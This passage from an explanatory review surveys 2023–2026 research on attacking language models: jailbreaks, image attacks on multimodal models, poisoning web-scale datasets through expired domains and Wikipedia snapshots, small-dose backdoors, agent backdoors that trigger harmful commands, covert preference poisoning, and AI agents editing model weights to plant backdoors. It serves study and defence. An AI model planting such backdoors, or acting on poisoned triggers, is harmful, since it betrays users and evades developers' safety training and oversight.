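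A further test avoids this problem. The team ran the same pictures through 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make them. These classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. So robust classifiers share something with human vision, but they differ from people much more than people differ from one another.

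The team chose these pictures because they caused disagreement, so the figures do not describe ordinary photographs. The study also had no ordinary classifiers for comparison, so it can't show whether adversarial training made the networks' judgments more like people's. Earlier work by Tal Golan, one of the researchers, suggests that it does. When he and two colleagues made simpler pictures that robust and ordinary networks classified differently, people tended to agree with the robust network. But among the 17 classifiers in the 2026 study, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often.

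## 2023 to 2026: poisoning and evasion of language models

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers pretrain it on a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, and then post-train it on smaller, chosen datasets so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. As with image models, an attacker can still tamper with the training data (poisoning) or with what the finished model reads (evasion). The perturbation budget used for images doesn't carry over to text, because a pixel's value can change slightly, from 120 to 121, but a word like "cat" can't.

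Researchers also have less need for a perturbation budget, the limit on how much an attacker may change an input. Rando and colleagues point out that the budget was meant to keep an image's correct answer the same, but instructions for building a bomb are a bad output whatever the user typed. An attacker who wants them can therefore type anything. An input that gets past a model's refusals is called a jailbreak.

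Someone who types a jailbreak doesn't need to hide it from anyone. Concealment can matter more in prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email that someone else's model will read.

### Why pictures are easier to attack with than text

Many language models also accept pictures, and an attacker can still adjust a picture a little at a time. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) compared attacks through text with attacks through pictures in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*. They counted an attack as successful if the model's answer contained a chosen toxic word or phrase.

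Their text attacks could change up to 30 tokens of a conversation. The better of two attacks made GPT-2, an older model without safety training, produce the phrase in 84% of trials. The same attack succeeded in 8% of trials on Vicuna, whose developers had trained it to avoid such language.

Such a low figure can result from a strong model or a weak attack. To find out which, the team tested the attacks on puzzles with known solutions. They searched by brute force for short pieces of text that made GPT-2 produce a particular unlikely word, then checked whether the attacks could find any text with the same effect. The better attack solved 11% of the puzzles, and 31% when allowed ten times as many tokens. Vicuna's 8% was therefore poor evidence of robustness, as were the high scores of image defences before they were tested with adaptive attacks.

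Ordinary projected gradient descent on pictures succeeded every time against all four models tested. The team set no real limit on the changes because the pictures started as random noise and contained nothing to preserve. Small changes were still enough, with an average ℓ2 size between 0.86 and 3.91, compared with about 12 for shifting every pixel value in a photograph by 8 levels.

Models that accept both text and images convert them into the same kind of numbers and process them together. An attacker can change those numbers almost continuously by adjusting pixels, but text allows only the fixed values that represent tokens. Carlini's team took the success of the image attacks as a sign that text attacks probably existed too, and conjectured that better search methods would find them.

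Their measure of harm was crude, counting as toxic an answer in which the model swore and then said it was joking. They also tested only small, open models from 2023. But in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) made single pictures that overrode safeguards for many requests and on more than one model, with success rates of up to 93%.

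Strong attacks through text did arrive, mostly from skilled people using role play, long conversations and persuasion. They find better jailbreaks than automatic searches through text, which Rando's group reports are still so inefficient that they come close to random search.

### Buying a share of the training data

Most poisoning research had assumed that the attacker could get poisoned examples into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) checked whether this was realistic for ten large image datasets.

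The publishers of such a dataset usually release only a list of web addresses with captions or names, and each developer downloads the pictures later. In the meantime, a website's owner can change its pictures, and anyone can buy the domain names that have expired. For $60, the team could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is at least 40,000 pictures. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of each of the ten datasets, and 0.79% of the most exposed one.

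Training data from Wikipedia can be poisoned even though volunteers undo vandalism within minutes on average. Many developers train on copies of the site, and Wikipedia copies its articles in a predictable order. If somebody changes an article just before it is copied, the false version stays in the copy even after a volunteer corrects the article.

Both vulnerabilities are easier to fix than most in this field. The team proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, so that software can reject any picture that has changed since the list came out. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted the idea, although the check also rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying articles in a random order or waiting for corrections before releasing the copies. At the time, they knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind.

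### A fixed number of documents

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining described attacks by the percentage of the training data that was poisoned. This implied that larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text and an attacker would need far more examples to make up, say, 0.01% of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch.

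Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through its training data. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. The team also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller model sizes and repeated every run three times, for a total of 72 models.

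The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, a measure of how hard its tokens are to predict. A perplexity of 50 means that predicting the next token is as hard as picking from 50 equally likely ones. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was more than 200 at every model size, but the attack did not work with 100.

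The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training for every model size, after roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

Poisoning post-training data gave a similar result. The team used OpenAI's public service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In another test, they trained Llama 3.1, an open model, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and again the amount of clean data made little difference. In a curve fitted to these results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size,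 so it stays almost constant. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well.

These results don't show that 250 documents could make a commercial chatbot dangerous. The team chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, but such output is more a nuisance than a danger. They did not test whether that backdoor would survive realistic post-training. For the backdoor that switched the language to German, they simulated safety training by teaching the model to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and in an open model with 6.9 billion parameters the rate fell almost to zero.

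Less reassuringly, Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and others in which backdoors in larger models survived safety training, although the researchers had planted them after pretraining. Nobody has repeated the 250-document experiment on a model much larger than 13 billion parameters, so the claim that the number stays constant is an extrapolation for the largest models now in use.

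### When the share of poison matters

A poisoner may want to make a model worse at everything, as the Poison Fountain project does. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied this kind of damage. They trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the data was poisoned, and compared their perplexity on clean text. If r is the poisoned share of the data, the results roughly followed

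perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model − 1 ≈ C × rᵃ

Theory suggests that a should be 2. Training takes a clean model to a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero. A small share of poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to r, and near the minimum a step of that length raises the loss in proportion to r². Halder and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the loss is smooth enough and the clean model is at a minimum.

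In the experiments, a was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training. Its value affects how much a developer gains by filtering. If a filter cuts the poisoned share from 1% to 0.01%, the damage falls by a factor of 10,000 when a is 2, 100 when a is 1, and only 10 when a is 0.5.

To explain such exponents, they solved a simplified model in which a few extreme examples carry much of the information. A learner can cap the influence of extreme examples, which loses some of that information, or let them count fully, which gives poison more influence. Let the chance that an example's size exceeds t be t^(−q), and let the learner use the best possible cap. Then

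a = q/(q + 2) if the number of examples is in proportion to the number of parameters
a = 2 − 2/q if examples greatly outnumber parameters

For q = 2, these give 0.5 and 1. When clean data is scarce, a poisoned example can land where there are too few clean examples to outweigh it, whereas plentiful clean data dilutes the poison everywhere. The mathematics is exact for the simplified model, but applying it to language models requires assumptions that nobody has established.

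This is consistent with Souly's constant number because the two teams measured different harms. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on clean documents does little to make a model unlearn what follows it. For general quality, clean text directly counteracts the poison. Poison Fountain would therefore probably need to supply a sizeable share of a model's data, rather than a few hundred documents, to do much damage.

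### Poison that survives training as an agent

An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as running commands on its user's computer. A backdoor in an agent could make it run an attacker's command. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoning only the pretraining data could create such a backdoor. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into agents with three more stages of training on clean data.

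They tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a kind of file path that could occur naturally in the victim's requests.

| Parameters | Success with the ordinary-looking trigger | Success with the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

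The later training did little to remove the backdoor. With the ordinary-looking trigger, the attack on the largest model succeeded 92.0% of the time after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last. The poisoned models were as capable as clean ones, and without the trigger they produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of samples.

The percentages in the table count a request as a success if the agent produced the command in any of 32 tries. This is reasonable for an attacker who can wait, but it makes the backdoor sound more reliable than it is. An agent that produced the command once in 50 tries on average would score about 48%.

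The attack also took much more poison than Souly's, since a share of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, or roughly 500,000 tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 1.4% of requests. Souly's team had reliably planted their gibberish backdoor with slightly fewer tokens. Producing a specific command is harder to learn than producing gibberish, and Hu's backdoor also had to survive the later training. The low-dose test used only the rare string as a trigger, so it is unknown how little poison the more dangerous trigger would need.

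Attack success rose with model size in every configuration, which is worrying because commercial models are far larger than 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, for example by isolating the agent from the rest of the computer or asking a person to confirm risky commands. These checks can be used without finding the poison or knowing the trigger.

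### What "unnoticeable" means for text

Carlini and colleagues note in their study of web-scale datasets that poison doesn't have to look right to a person. Souly's poisoned documents ended in random tokens that any reader would have found odd. An automatic filter might catch those too, but it may miss poison written in ordinary prose.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, made poisoned text that filters could hardly recognise even when given a full description of the attack. They instructed a model to favour a particular target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to everyday questions, such as converting a temperature to Fahrenheit. They then removed everything that seemed to refer to the target. Other models trained on these answers still picked up the preference. When asked for their favourite president or country, for example,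 they often named the target, while models trained on clean answers almost never did.

The team tested 11 defences that work on the data before training. None of the main filters removed more than 6% of the poisoned examples, although they had caught nearly all of the poisoned data in several older attacks. One filter, which was given the United Kingdom as the target, removed a list of things people forget for a party, apparently because it included the British term "bin liners".

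The attack survived these defences, but they sometimes greatly reduced its effect. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after three treatments of the training data. Randomly removing a tenth of the examples served as the control.

| Target | Random tenth removed | Filter that knew the attack | Every answer reworded by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
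| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Rewording more than halved the effect for three targets and seems to have done nothing for the fourth. Another defence used a classifier trained on real poison for the same four targets, data that a real defender would not have. It reduced the Stalin attack to zero but left the other three at 34% to 56%.

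These tests used only poisoned training examples, which favors the attacker. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the effect depended on the percentage poisoned. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000, which is also 40% poisoned. This differs from Souly's result, perhaps because every clean answer counteracts a preference that has no trigger. The team also made a version with a trigger, but did not report how its success varied with the amount of poison.

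Questioning a trained model can reveal poisoning that is hard to see in its training data. A judge model flagged every direct interview with models that had the plain pro-Reagan preference as suspicious, but it also flagged 30% of interviews with a clean model. It did substantially worse on models with the triggered version, which show the preference only when the trigger subject comes up. An automated auditing tool barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones for either version. The poisoned answers looked harmless to the researchers, who did not formally test whether other people could spot them.

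### Backdoors without poisoned data

Filtering the training data doesn't stop an attacker who never touches it. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to plant backdoors by directly editing the parameters of trained models that process both images and text. The attacker publishes the altered model for others to download, much like the dishonest supplier in *BadNets*, but doesn't need to do any training.

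The triggers were faint patterns that changed each pixel value by at most 4 levels. In models that screen images for unsafe content, they made the model rate as safe 93% to 100% of the images it had previously flagged. In models that read text from documents, they produced the attacker's chosen answer 78% to 100% of the time. The agents edited at most 0.023% of the parameters, and performance on ordinary images hardly changed. Each attack cost less than $30. One agent's safety filter stopped the agent from working on one of the models, but the other runs went ahead.

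Dabholkar and colleagues call the triggers imperceptible because a standard measure of image quality stayed above 36 decibels. This adds almost no information beyond the limit on how much each pixel value can change, since changing every value by 4 levels gives about 36 decibels whatever the pattern. The claim is plausible because people did no better than chance at spotting changes of this size in an earlier test on photographs of faces. However, nobody has tested these patterns on people.

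The edits were easier to find than the triggers. A separate AI agent that could read a model's parameters, but not run the model, identified every altered model and flagged no clean ones. The test covered only a few models, and the agents that planted the backdoors had not tried to hide their edits from this kind of inspection. Goldwasser's cryptographic backdoors suggest that an attacker who did try could in principle hide them better.

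### Is the field making progress?

Rando and colleagues think that research on attacking and defending language models has become harder, partly because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. A model that repeats a harmful sentence the user has just typed has technically produced harmful text, but the user has learned nothing. Attackers may also have more power than before. In some studies they can retrain the model as well as choose its input, and being able to retrain the model would have made attacks on image classifiers trivial.

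The problems are also harder to solve. A certificate proves that a model resists input changes within an exact limit, and jailbreaks have no such limit. Developers instead train models against known attacks or add filters, but they cannot prove how much protection these measures give.

Evaluation has also become less certain. Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. A defence that uses a filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly because both miss the same attacks. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so a later team may be unable to repeat a result.

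Poisoning has all of these difficulties. An attacker may plant a backdoor in a language model for a vague goal, such as spreading misinformation, whereas a backdoor in a classifier produces one wrong label. Post-training may overwrite what the model learned in pretraining. A rigorous test would compare poisoned and clean models trained from scratch, but a single training run for a leading model can cost millions of dollars.

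Rando's group also discuss four objections to their pessimism. One is that the field looks less successful because it has moved from toy problems to real ones, but they doubt that researchers who can't solve a precise problem will do better on a vague one.

A user can split a forbidden question into several harmless ones, and the answers together may give the same information. This is a difficulty for another objection, that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images because a chatbot can never explain how to make explosives, while a classifier must output "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat.

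Some companies rely on several layers of safeguards and keep the details secret, which may be enough to make successful attacks rare. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users, but it also prevents outsiders from testing the system properly. To the claim that newer models are already safer, they reply that failures may have become rarer on average, but the worst case has barely improved and most models still produce harmful output under attack. The average may be good enough for judging rude language, but it is a poor guide where one successful attack could do great harm.

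They recommend that researchers who want to understand these attacks work on narrow problems with exact measures of success. Souly's gibberish test, which Rando helped to run, is a good example. Hu's study, which Rando also worked on, came closer to a real attack, but computing costs limited it to small models.
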